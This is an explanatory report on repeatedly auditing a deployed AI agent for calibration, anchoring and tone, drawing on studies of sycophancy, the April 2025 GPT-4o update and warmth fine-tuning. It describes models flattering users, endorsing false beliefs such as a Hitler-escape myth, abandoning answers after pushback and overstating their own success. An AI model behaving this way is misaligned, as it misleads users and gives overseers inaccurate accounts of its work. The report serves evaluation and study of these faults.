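| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% |

Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced the overconfidence by up to 15 points. For GPT-5.2 Codex, though, it lowered the estimates for good and bad work about equally, so the reviewer became more cautious without getting better at finding failures. A simple statistical correction of the original estimates gave much better calibration, with an error of 0.01 against 0.30.

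Measured calibration also depends on when the auditor asks for an estimate. When a copy of Opus 4.5 judged work in progress, its average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters, for successes and failures alike. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found the opposite in Claude Sonnet models, which became more overconfident as they worked. These results don't contradict each other, because the studies used different models and tasks, and Barkan and colleagues asked the working agent itself rather than a copy. But an auditor who asks halfway through in one wave and at the end in the next could record a large change even if the agent hasn't changed.

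Barkan and colleagues also compared models within families, asking each model to predict its success on 1,140 short programming tasks before attempting them. All the models were overconfident. Overconfidence decreased steadily from weaker to stronger Claude models but showed no trend among the GPT or Llama models.

Rabanser and colleagues made the longest comparison, testing agents built on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. On GAIA, a set of research tasks, newer models estimated their overall success rate more accurately but were no better at identifying which tasks they had failed, and some of the latest were worse at this.

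Their other benchmark, τ-bench, simulates customer service for an airline and is closer to the shop's case. All the agents were severely overconfident on it. For all but Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7, which did modestly better, handing the least confident cases to a human would have worked no better than choosing cases at random. The test had only 26 tasks, so it could have missed a weak link between confidence and success in the other agents.

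Only 26 of the original 50 items were used because the other 24 had errors, such as wrong answer keys. Removing those 24 improved the agents' measured calibration, since an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident if the key is wrong. An answer key that goes out of date between waves would also make such an agent look overconfident.

An agent's history can change its confidence too. Barkan and colleagues offered models nine programming jobs in a row, paying a dollar for each success and charging a dollar for each failure. They showed the models their earlier results and chose the jobs so that each model could do about half of them. Claude Sonnet 3.5 soon learned to accept only about half of the jobs, while GPT-4.1 barely changed. A shop agent that remembers which refunds went wrong may therefore be better calibrated than a copy without that memory.

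## How is susceptibility to anchoring measured?

In 1974 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman rigged a wheel of fortune to stop at 10 or 65. They asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked for the percentage itself. The median estimate was 25% after a 10 and 45% after a 65. In another experiment, people had five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 2,250 for those who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 for those who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320, so people had probably worked out the first few steps and adjusted too little from there. Psychologists call the starting number in both experiments an anchor.

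### The anchoring index

Karen Jacowitz and Kahneman proposed a measure of the effect in 1995:

index = (median estimate after high anchor − median estimate after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

An index of 0 means the anchor made no difference, and 1 means the estimates moved as far apart as the anchors. The wheel-of-fortune experiment has an index of (45 − 25)/(65 − 10) = 0.36. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual human range at about 0.4 to 0.6.

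Suppose the online shop's auditor asks the agent how many kettles customers will return next year, after showing it either 100 or 500:

| | Median after 100 | Median after 500 | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 220 | 340 | 120/400 = 0.30 |
| June | 260 | 300 | 40/400 = 0.10 |

On this question the anchor's pull has fallen by two-thirds. The auditor doesn't need to know how many kettles will come back.

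The formula uses medians because a few extreme answers can distort an average. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) found that 3% to 4% of a model's estimates of invented quantities were many orders of magnitude above a very small anchor.

A battery may include questions about both kettles and warehouse stock, where the numbers differ by a factor of a thousand. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) therefore takes the natural logarithm of every estimate and anchor before calculating the index, so that the index compares ratios. With logarithms, the shop's figures become 0.27 and 0.09. The index works with or without logarithms, as long as both waves use the same version.

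The result also depends on whether the auditor keeps the minus signs. Huang and colleagues drop them before averaging because models sometimes moved away from the anchor. If random variation gives an agent an index of +0.1 on half the questions and −0.1 on the rest, its average is zero with the signs and 0.1 without them. Dropping the signs would therefore make an agent whose answers had only become more variable seem more prone to anchoring.

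One question isn't enough to establish drift. Suppose the change in the index varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.3. With ten questions, the minimum detectable change is 2.8 × 0.3/√10 = 0.27, so the audit would probably miss a fall from 0.30 to 0.10. With 30 questions, the minimum detectable change is 0.15.

### Designing the test

The high and low anchors belong in separate sessions, because if the agent sees an anchor of 100 and then one of 500 in the same conversation, its second estimate may depend on its first. Jhang sends each question in its own call, in shuffled order.

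Some sessions should have no anchor, so that they can serve as controls. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) identifies anchoring by comparing estimates made with and without an earlier question about a number. Controls can also show which anchor has the larger effect. If the shop's agent estimates 230 returns without an anchor, the low anchor of 100 moved its January estimate by 10 and the high anchor of 500 moved it by 110.

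The prompt should make clear that the anchor is irrelevant. Jhang tells the model that the number came from an unrelated random-number generator and asks whether the true figure is higher or lower. In an earlier adaptation for GPT-3, *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases* (2022) instead presented the anchor as an upper or lower limit on the true answer. A true limit is useful information, so it may be sensible for the model to move its estimate towards it.

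Famous questions are risky because a model's training data probably includes descriptions of the experiment. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) used Tversky and Kahneman's question only to check that its method worked, and added other questions and anchor pairs. Across six open models, anchors mostly shifted the probabilities of possible answers in the expected direction, but by very different amounts. A battery also needs several families of questions, not just several wordings of one question.

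### When a number should move the estimate

If the workshop tells the shop's agent that repairs now take 40 days, the agent should raise its estimate. An agent that ignored every number it read would get the best possible score, zero, on a test with random anchors, but it would fail at its job because it would also ignore relevant numbers like this one.

Jhang tests for this by giving the same number two different descriptions. In one version it comes from the random-number generator, and in the other from a "reliable reference source". Subtracting the first index from the second shows how well the model distinguishes them. For the shop, the results might be:

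| | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Index for a random number | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Index for a figure from the workshop | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Difference | 0.50 | 0.03 |

The agent has almost stopped using the workshop's figures, so customers will hear out-of-date repair times. An audit that used only random numbers would miss this and report an improvement.

Jhang's "reliable" numbers were all wrong by a factor of 1.5, so a model was right to ignore them if it already knew the answer. The shop's auditor can avoid this problem by using a correct figure that the agent couldn't get from anywhere else.

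### What a model already knows

Bose's experiments suggest that what a model knows can matter more than any general tendency to follow anchors. Bose tested gpt-oss-120b, a downloadable OpenAI model, on general knowledge and on invented quantities, such as facts about nonexistent commodities. On general knowledge, the median index was exactly zero in every condition. On invented quantities, it was between 0.90 and 1.01, so the model more or less repeated the anchor.

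The second result may not show a bias. As Bose points out, the anchor was the only information the model had about an invented quantity, and using it is arguably rational. People also anchor when they know something about the answer but not enough to be sure. Bose didn't test questions of that kind, which are probably the most useful for an audit, because the index is already at its floor on facts the model knows and close to its ceiling on quantities nobody could know.

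A battery can also become too easy as models improve. Huang and colleagues chose questions that the models of the time couldn't answer. In 2026, Jhang reused some of them, added new ones and screened each model on a sample of ten. GPT-6.1 Sol (through OpenAI's Codex) and Gemini 3.8 Flash could already answer too many, so Jhang dropped their anchoring results from the formal tests. An operator who upgraded to such a model could see the index fall to zero just because the new model could answer the questions. The no-anchor control helps detect this, because its accuracy would rise at the same time.

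*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work reporting that models can resist an anchor when they are confidently wrong, while unconfident models remain susceptible even when they are accurate. A change in an agent's confidence could therefore change its anchoring index without any change in what it knows.

Telling gpt-oss-120b that it was in a study of anchoring only moved its anchoring index on invented quantities from 0.95 to 1.01. By contrast, naming a famous conformity experiment raised the model's agreement with a wrong majority from 0% to 83%. Recognising the test may therefore be a smaller problem for anchoring than for some other properties, though this evidence comes from one model.

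### Do reasoning models resist anchors better?

Huang and colleagues ran the largest of these comparisons, with 11 models and 100 questions. For 60 questions, they first asked the model whether the answer was higher or lower than the anchor (for example, whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords) and then asked for a figure. They put an irrelevant sentence before each of the other 40. For example, a sentence about a slot machine stopping on 114 preceded a question about a pelican's weight. They asked each question 100 times per condition, or 30 times for one expensive model.

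A question counted as anchored if the difference was both statistically significant and large. The threshold for a large difference was an index above 0.4 on the first test and an average change of more than 20% in the answer on the second.

| Model | Average index, higher-or-lower test | Questions anchored, higher-or-lower test | Questions anchored, irrelevant-sentence test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.394 | 38.3% | 29.0% |
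| GPT-4o mini | 0.475 | 48.3% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.340 | 36.7% | 12.8% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning on | 0.321 | 33.3% | 5.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (a reasoning model) | 0.278 | 31.7% | 15.0% |

Huang and colleagues' table only weakly supports their conclusion that reasoning helps. DeepSeek-R1 beat GPT-4o by three questions out of 60 on the first test and did slightly worse on the second. The two models also differ in many ways besides reasoning. The gap between small and large models is clearer, particularly on the irrelevant sentences.

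A study in a more realistic setting offers some support. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) told seller agents to use anchoring in price negotiations and found that it influenced the models much as it does people. According to Jhang's summary, reasoning models were less affected. But an opening price is also a clue to what the seller will accept, so part of that influence may be reasonable.

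### Prompts meant to reduce anchoring

No prompt reliably removes anchoring. Huang and colleagues tried several remedies, and none eliminated it. Jhang cites earlier experiments in which stronger GPT models stayed anchored even when told to reason step by step or to ignore the anchor.

Jhang's own remedy was to ask for five weighted estimates instead of one and average them. The average index for a random anchor changed as follows:

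| Model | One estimate | Five estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 0.946 | 0.338 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.039 | 0.197 |

The same instruction greatly reduced anchoring in Qwen3 and seems to have increased it in the other model, though these are descriptive averages, not formal tests. If the shop adds such an instruction to its system prompt because it helps the current model, it should repeat the test whenever the model changes.

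Even the answer scale may matter. In a small pilot, Jhang asked GPT-4o mini for five estimates of a proportion, on a scale of either 0 to 100 or 0 to 13. The gap between estimates made with high and low anchors was 3.3 percentage points on the first scale and 0.9 on the second. With four problems per condition, this difference could be chance, but an auditor can easily keep the scale fixed.

### Anchors in an agent's own context

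In ordinary use, an agent's anchors come from the customer, documents and its own earlier work, not random numbers.

A user's first guess is the simplest anchor. *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations* (2026) tested how a suggested price affects the price a model recommends. Timing had the largest effect. After a single "Are you sure?", Claude often dropped its own recommendation and adopted the suggested price, even an implausible one, while ChatGPT revised more cautiously.

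Susceptibility to anchoring can look like agreement with a user's false claim, but an auditor can separate the two by changing where the number comes from. Suppose a customer says, "I'd guess the repair takes 60 days," in one session, and the prompt describes 60 as a random number in another. If only the customer's guess moves the agent's estimate, the agent is probably deferring to the customer. If both move the estimate equally, the number is enough to move it regardless of its source.

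To test anchoring by retrieved documents, the auditor can add a page to the agent's search results and change one figure in it, keeping the rest of the page identical. A page about repair times for lawnmowers should hardly affect an estimate for kettles, while the workshop's current page on kettles should affect it. Jhang describes AnchorBench, a 2026 benchmark that also separates plausible from irrelevant anchors and tests several ways they can enter a prompt.

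An agent can anchor on its own earlier estimate, much as people in Tversky and Kahneman's multiplication task anchored on their first few steps. The trading agents that Arike and colleagues tested seemed to copy the pattern of their own past trades, and agents could do something similar with numerical estimates. To test this, the auditor can save a session in which the agent has estimated a repair time, make two copies, and change the old estimate to 5 days in one and 20 in the other. The agent then gets the workshop's actual schedule in both copies and revises its estimate. The schedule should determine the answer, so the two copies ought to agree. If the median revised estimates are 9 and 12 days, the index is (12 − 9)/(20 − 5) = 0.20.

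Stored memory can carry such an estimate into later conversations, which is another reason to test both a fresh copy and the agent in use.

### How little repeated evidence there is

Published audits that repeat an anchoring test on the same deployed agent are hard to find, and most of the evidence comes from comparing different models. *Anchoring Bias in Generative AI*, for example, gave several models the same pricing scenario and found an anchoring index of 13% for GPT-4o and 6% for GPT-4.5. The other models gave the same answer every time, whatever the anchor. The difference between the two GPT models suggests that an upgrade can change the index, but one scenario can't show how much it would change on other questions.

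In *A Manager and an AI Walk into a Bar*, Chen, Kirshner and colleagues report one of the few repeated measurements of biases like these. They tested for 18 decision biases, including overconfidence and the sunk-cost fallacy (continuing a bad project because of money already spent), but not anchoring. They ran the experiments on an early version of ChatGPT in January and February 2023 and later repeated them on the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5. Facchini describes the two sets of responses as largely consistent.

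The comparison between the two waves is weak evidence of stability. The first wave used ten conversations per test in the chat window, and the second used 30 calls per condition through the API. In the first wave, ChatGPT made a classic probability error in all ten conversations. A model that made the error only 70% of the time would still make it in all ten about once in every 35 sets of ten conversations, so even a large change could go unnoticed.

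In another test, the models had to imitate random coin tosses. People tend to switch too often between heads and tails, which produces a negative correlation between one toss and the next. The early ChatGPT's average correlation was −0.03, with a 95% interval from −0.29 to 0.24, and the later GPT-3.5's was −0.11. ChatGPT's interval is too wide to show whether the correlation changed. GPT-4, tested at the same time as the later GPT-3.5, switched more often, with a correlation of −0.34.

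## How is tone measured, and what has changed it?

Auditors have no answer key for tone, so they quantify it by rating replies on a scale, comparing old and new replies side by side, or counting features such as praise.

### Rating scales

A rating scale works best when its points describe something a rater can see. *Measuring Personality Drift Across LLM Model Versions*, a small independent project from June 2026, scores replies from 1 to 7 on eight qualities, including hedging, warmth and directness. Directness, for example, depends on whether a reply opens with the answer or with caveats.

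A single sycophancy score can hide which behaviour has changed. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) had 877 people read chatbot conversations and rate the chatbots. The resulting scale has eight items in three groups: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (such as excessive flattery) and excitement. Chatbots that seemed empathetic also scored higher on uncritical agreement and excitement but not on obsequiousness, so raters can distinguish warmth from fawning.

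Model judges were worse than people at separating these qualities. Rehani and colleagues tested chatbots instructed to either flatter or challenge the user. People rated the two kinds of chatbot about 0.4 points apart in excitement on a five-point scale, while GPT-4, Claude and Gemini rated them about two points apart. The models may have classified a chatbot as sycophantic and then scored every item to match. In an audit, a judge like this could report a loss of enthusiasm when the agent had only stopped flattering people.

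A model judge can also score too high. In *EmplifAI* (2026), a study of Japanese medical conversations, Gemini gave one OpenAI model 5 out of 5 for empathy, while people gave it 4.03. If a judge gives full marks, its later scores can't show improvement and may miss a small decline.

### Comparing old and new replies

A rater who can't decide between a 5 and a 6 may still see that one reply is warmer than another. In a blind pairwise comparison, the auditor shows raters the January and June replies to the same message, in random order and without dates, and asks which is warmer. If nothing has changed, raters should choose the June reply about half the time. A 60% win rate for June over 200 different probes has a 95% interval of about 53% to 67%, so it would be evidence of a change. The win rate wouldn't show how large the change was, because raters may notice even a slight difference every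 time.

Raters asked which reply is warmer are judging tone, but if they are asked which reply they prefer, some may choose one because it is flattering. A model judge may also favour replies that resemble its own. For this reason, the personality project used Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge Claude, but the project also had Gemini 2.5 Flash score its own replies.

### Counting features

Software can count words, apologies or hedges such as "perhaps" the same way in every wave, but counting ignores context, so "Great, another delay" would count as praise. Counts also rise with the amount of text. If the online shop's agent used 40 phrases of praise in 20,000 words in January and 60 in 30,000 words in June, its rate of praise stayed at two phrases per 1,000 words.

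A model can count features that have no fixed wording if the question is narrow. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a judge model the definition of one behaviour and uses it to classify whether a message shows that behaviour.

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, go further and ask whether the praise was deserved. A model finds the sentences that praise the user, labels each as praise for the person, the process or the outcome, and grades its strength from 0 to 1. The grades for each label add up to the observed praise, P. The warranted praise, W, depends on how good the user's contribution was (V) and how good one would expect it to be (E):

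W = α × σ(β₀ + β₁(V − E))

The S-shaped function σ keeps W within limits, and the method fits α and the two βs to people's judgements of which replies went too far. Excess praise is P − W, or zero if W is larger. Warm congratulations for solving a simple sum may therefore be appropriate for a five-year-old but excessive for an engineer.

This measure ranked an excessive reply above an acceptable one 92% of the time, compared with 70% for GPT-5.4 as an ordinary judge. Some of that advantage may come from fitting the measure to labels by two of the researchers. Those two agreed at 0.74 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but two experienced schoolteachers who had never seen the method agreed with them at only 0.45.

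### How well do raters agree?

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, had research assistants and Claude Sonnet 4 rate how much a chatbot flattered and agreed with people seeking advice. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) studied emotional-support replies, and *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) covered emotionally and ethically sensitive conversations. The figures below are different statistics, so they are only roughly comparable.

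| Quality | Source | People with each other | Model with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of praise in a sentence | Vennemeyer and colleagues | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Flattery | Conlon and Schwardmann | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| Agreement with the user | Conlon and Schwardmann | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Endorsing the user | *What Users Cannot See* | 0.40 | 0.63–0.65 |
| Respectful tone | *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* | 0.68 | 0.54 |
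| Empathy | *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* | 0.72 | 0.65 |

People agree fairly well on whether a sentence contains praise and poorly on how flattering a whole conversation is. The last two figures for people are also flattering in their own way, because they describe the average of three raters, which is steadier than any one rater. If two raters' scores correlate at r, the average of k raters has a reliability of

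kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]

so with r = 0.22 an auditor would need ten raters to reach 0.74.

An audit can tolerate some disagreement over single replies because it compares averages. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that people and model judges agreed much better on a model's average score than on individual replies. Averaging reduces random errors but not a judge's consistent preferences. Claude rated Conlon and Schwardmann's standard chatbot 6.3 out of 9 for flattery, while people rated it 5.4. But when a new prompt made the chatbot more sycophantic, the two ratings rose by similar amounts, 0.6 and 0.7 points, so either kind of rater could have measured the change.

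### Scoring tone separately from correctness

A judge who notices that an answer is wrong may mark down its tone as well. The auditor can test for this by writing right and wrong answers in two styles and having the judge rate only their warmth, from 1 to 5:

| | Friendly wording | Curt wording |
|---|---|---|
| "You have 30 days" (right) | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| "You have 60 days" (wrong) | 3.6 | 1.9 |

This judge takes 0.9 points off the friendly reply for containing a mistake, so a fall in the agent's accuracy would look like a fall in warmth. It may help to withhold the answer key from the tone judge and score correctness in a separate call.

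The mix of replies can also affect measured tone. If the shop's agent starts refusing more refunds, its average reply may sound colder even though it words its refusals and approvals exactly as before. Comparing refusals and approvals separately avoids mistaking this for a change in wording.

Agreement with the user needs to be tested separately, and *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) does this without a judge or an answer key. The model is given the same quarrel as told by each side, and each time it classifies the narrator as in the wrong or not. If it finds neither narrator in the wrong, it is probably agreeing with whoever tells the story.

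### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known change in tone happened in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o, fully released on 25 April, made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. This was product drift, since OpenAI had released a retrained model under an existing name.

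The update added a reward signal to the model's training, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. In an early assessment that outsiders can't verify, the company said it believed the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

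Before the release, OpenAI's offline test results in areas such as maths, coding, chat and personality generally looked good. Users also seemed to like the new model in an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new model and compares the results. But some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time but hadn't told these testers to look for it, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style.

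OpenAI had no launch test that tracked sycophancy. It was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but hadn't made that research part of the release process. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. The company trusted the users' reactions over the testers' doubts, and later called this "the wrong call".

The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the fault because it partly measured thumbs-up ratings, which the update had trained the model to earn. A model that had learned to please people at the expense of honesty was likely to pass.

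By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version of the model on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours. OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to let personality problems block a launch, even if A/B results look good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, try some models on volunteers before release, and announce even subtle updates.

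### Was GPT-5 too cold?

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the main model scored 0.052 for sycophancy on a fixed set of test conversations, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). In early tests on real traffic, sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users.

TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI tweaks GPT-5 to make it ‘warmer and less annoying’* (2025) reports that many users complained that GPT-5's answers were shorter and less engaging. OpenAI had also removed the older models from ChatGPT, but a day after the launch it said that Plus subscribers could keep using GPT-4o (quoted in Willison, 2025).

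Later that month OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback* reports that the model would say "good question" and "great start" more often, and that internal tests found no increase in flattery. Both can be true because a simple count of praise would rise with every "good question", while a test for undeserved praise or false agreement might not.

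The complaints show that some people missed GPT-4o but not how many, since satisfied users have less reason to post. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants chatted with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 in March 2026 without knowing which they had, and they found GPT-5.2 slightly more enjoyable. But GPT-5.2 is a later model than the one people complained about, and a three-minute chat about an economic decision is weak evidence of how people feel about a model after months of daily use.

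### Measurements since then

OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model again on 3 October 2025. An addendum to the GPT-5 system card compares the updated model with the 15 August version and adds a test set for emotional reliance. The company says its work with mental health experts cut unsatisfactory replies in sensitive conversations by 65–80%. The update may help explain why Kirgis and colleagues found that ChatGPT-5 behaved much better in October than in August.

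Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) measured sycophancy in about 38,000 real conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked what to do in their own lives. An automatic grader looked for failures by Claude to push back, hold a position, keep praise proportionate or speak frankly. It found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when users pushed back and 9% when they didn't.

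Anthropic then trained Claude Opus 4.7 on invented relationship problems in which users press for agreement. To test the model, the company had it continue real conversations in which earlier Claude models had been sycophantic, as if it had written the earlier replies itself. Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in conversations about relationships, and it also improved on other subjects.

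Continuing a sycophantic conversation is a hard test, but choosing conversations where older models failed may favour the new model. Some of those failures were probably chance, so even an equally sycophantic model might do better on the same conversations. The grader was also a Claude model, though Anthropic checked a small sample by hand. Anthropic says it can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new training data.

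The personality project compared the same two models and found them almost identical, with no average difference above 0.6 points on its seven-point scales. Its prompts were mostly about software and technical decisions, and only five of the 30 tested resistance to pushback. The project concludes that minor upgrades are safe with a well-written system prompt. That claim is far too broad to rest on these 30 prompts, which would have missed the change in relationship advice.

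Subject matter also strongly affects praise. Vennemeyer and colleagues found excessive praise in 41.9% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's replies about moral reasoning and 0.3% of those about chemistry. Tone tests for the shop should therefore include customers who are upset, proud or sure they are right, as well as people asking about delivery times.

The direction of change across the industry is uncertain. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 requests for advice to 102 other models. Every model gave more arguments for the user's inclination than against it, but they found no significant trend in this measure, in flattery or in agreement from 2024 onwards. Their judge, Claude Sonnet 4, was retired during the study, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the models they added after April 2026. If one judge was stricter than the other, that could have hidden a recent trend.

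Stanford researchers who retested known weaknesses of language models got a different result, according to the Russian magazine TechInsider. Nearly half of the weaknesses had disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them, but the tendency to agree with users had grown. This result and the earlier one may both be true, since a model can give the same balance of arguments as before and still give in more often when a user insists.

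### Is there a right tone?

One view is that users should choose the tone. After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* argued that "a single default can't capture every preference" among 500 million weekly users, and promised a choice of personalities. Caddy (2026), in *I thought AI's constant praise was annoying*, dislikes the validation but found people who love it. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* argues that people form strong bonds with particular models and should get several months' notice before losing one.

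Others treat tone as a safety matter. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the GPT-4o update clearly violated OpenAI's written rules for its models, which have a section against sycophancy. On this view, the update showed that a company can release a model whose goals differ from the ones it intended. OpenAI linked the update to risks such as emotional over-reliance, and Anthropic warns that telling people what they want to hear may harm them in the long run.

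Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment suggests that one-sided content is more dangerous than a flattering manner. About 1,500 people said which way they were leaning on a decision, and some of them then discussed it with a chatbot. Although the standard chatbot was sycophantic, it brought people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. Making the chatbot more sycophantic removed most of this effect. The share of supporting arguments predicted people's choices best, and flattery predicted them least. Most of the decisions were economic, so the result may not apply to people in distress.

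People rated the more sycophantic chatbot as slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the standard one. Raters in Rehani and colleagues' study likewise trusted enthusiastic chatbots more and obsequious ones less, although the flattery they read was aimed at someone else.

This evidence supports letting users choose how warm an agent is while holding the agent to a fixed standard on agreement. However, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that warmth and agreement may not be separable in training. An operator who offers a friendlier setting should therefore test it for agreement with false claims as well as for warmth.

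## When does improving one property make another worse?

A provider that makes a model friendlier, more cautious or harder to sway can make it worse in other ways. OpenAI got complaints about tone when GPT-4o became too flattering, and again when many users found GPT-5 cold. If a repeated audit finds one score up and another down, there are two main explanations. The update may have made the agent worse at something, or it may have caused a threshold shift, where the agent objects, refuses or abstains more readily but is no better at telling when it should.

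### Training models to be warm

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether training models to be warmer makes them less accurate. They took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and told GPT-4o to rewrite the replies in a warmer style without changing the meaning or the facts. They then fine-tuned five models (Llama 3.1 in two sizes, Mistral Small, Qwen2.5 32B and GPT-4o) on the rewritten conversations and compared each warm model with its original.

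| Type of question | Rise in wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 8.6 points |
| Common misconceptions | 8.4 points |
| Disinformation and conspiracy theories | 5.4 points |
| General knowledge | 4.9 points |

After adjusting for differences between models and tasks, they found that warmth training raised the error rate by an average of 7.43 percentage points. They also report an average relative increase of 60.3%, which sounds much larger because the original models made few mistakes on some tasks. A rise from 4% to 8%, for example, is only four points but doubles the number of errors. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, and the University of Oxford press release *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* repeats it. That whole range is above the average increase for each of the four tasks, so it can only describe particular models or conditions.

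In an example from the press release, a user asked whether Hitler escaped to Argentina. The original model corrected the user, while the warm model described the story as an "intriguing piece of history" supported by declassified documents.

Ibrahim and colleagues then added a sentence to each question, such as one expressing an emotion or a mistaken belief about the answer. The gap between the warm and original models changed as follows:

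| What the user added | Extra errors by warm models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.43 points |
| Any emotion | 8.87 points |
| Sadness | 11.9 points |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.24 points |
| A false belief | 11 points |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

The last two rows come from a separate analysis, in which the gap on plain questions was 6.8 points. Overall, the warm models were about 40% more likely, in relative terms, to endorse a user's false belief. An auditor who asks only neutral questions would therefore underestimate the damage among customers who are upset or mistaken.

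Standard tests would have missed most of the effect. The warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, except that the smallest Llama lost 8.6 points on MMLU. They also refused harmful requests about as often. The warm models' replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

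Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, to check whether any fine-tuning would have done the same harm. The cold models' error rates ranged from 13 points lower than the originals' to three points higher. Asking for warmth in the system prompt, which any operator can do, had weaker and less consistent effects than training, but it could still raise error rates by up to 14 points when the user stated a false belief.

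### Was warmth the cause?

All five models date from 2024. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, repeated the training on Llama 3.1 8B and two other small models, and added a control that the Oxford study lacked. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on the original ChatGPT replies, with no change of tone. These are the average changes on three tests that both studies used (TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA):

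| Model | Trained on original replies | Trained on warm replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −4.3 points | −6.0 points |
| Qwen3 8B | −5.7 points | −6.3 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | −9.0 points | −5.3 points |

Training on the unaltered replies did about as much damage as training on the warm ones. Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the damage comes from a mismatch between the training conversations and the tests, and that warmth is not the root cause.

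The two controls gave conflicting results, and both have confounds. In the Oxford study, GPT-4o wrote the cold replies and may have improved on the old ChatGPT answers while making them terser, which would hide any harm from fine-tuning itself. Shi and colleagues used nearly ten times as many conversations, so their models had more opportunity to lose other skills. They also used multiple-choice versions of two of the tests. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cheung and Yang, 2026) avoided that format because warmth training makes models worse at following it, regardless of their knowledge.

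Both studies agree that a model fine-tuned on friendly conversations answered factual questions worse than before. Warmth probably caused some of this loss in the 2024 models, but how much is unresolved. The loss matters more to an operator than the dispute over its cause, and an auditor would need to report it whichever explanation is right.

A study of models playing characters gives similarly mixed evidence. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) found that more agreeable characters were more sycophantic in nine of 13 open models. But most of the models were less sycophantic when playing a character than when not playing one.

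### The same tension in current models

Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, made models less agreeable and checked whether they became cold. They tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in conversations where a simulated user pushes for agreement over five messages. One set of 390 scenarios tests for sycophancy, and another 110 test whether the model acknowledges the feelings and circumstances the user has described.

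They ran each model with an ordinary system prompt and with one that put accuracy first. They also gave four of the models a third prompt that asked for firmness about facts together with proportionate warmth. The table shows failure rates for two of those four:

| | Ordinary prompt | Accuracy prompt | Balanced prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash: sycophantic | 64.4% | 7.4% | 24.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash: cold or dismissive | 5.5% | 41.8% | 0.9% |
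| GPT-6 Astra: sycophantic | 27.4% | 3.1% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra: cold or dismissive | 0.9% | 15.5% | at most 0.9% |

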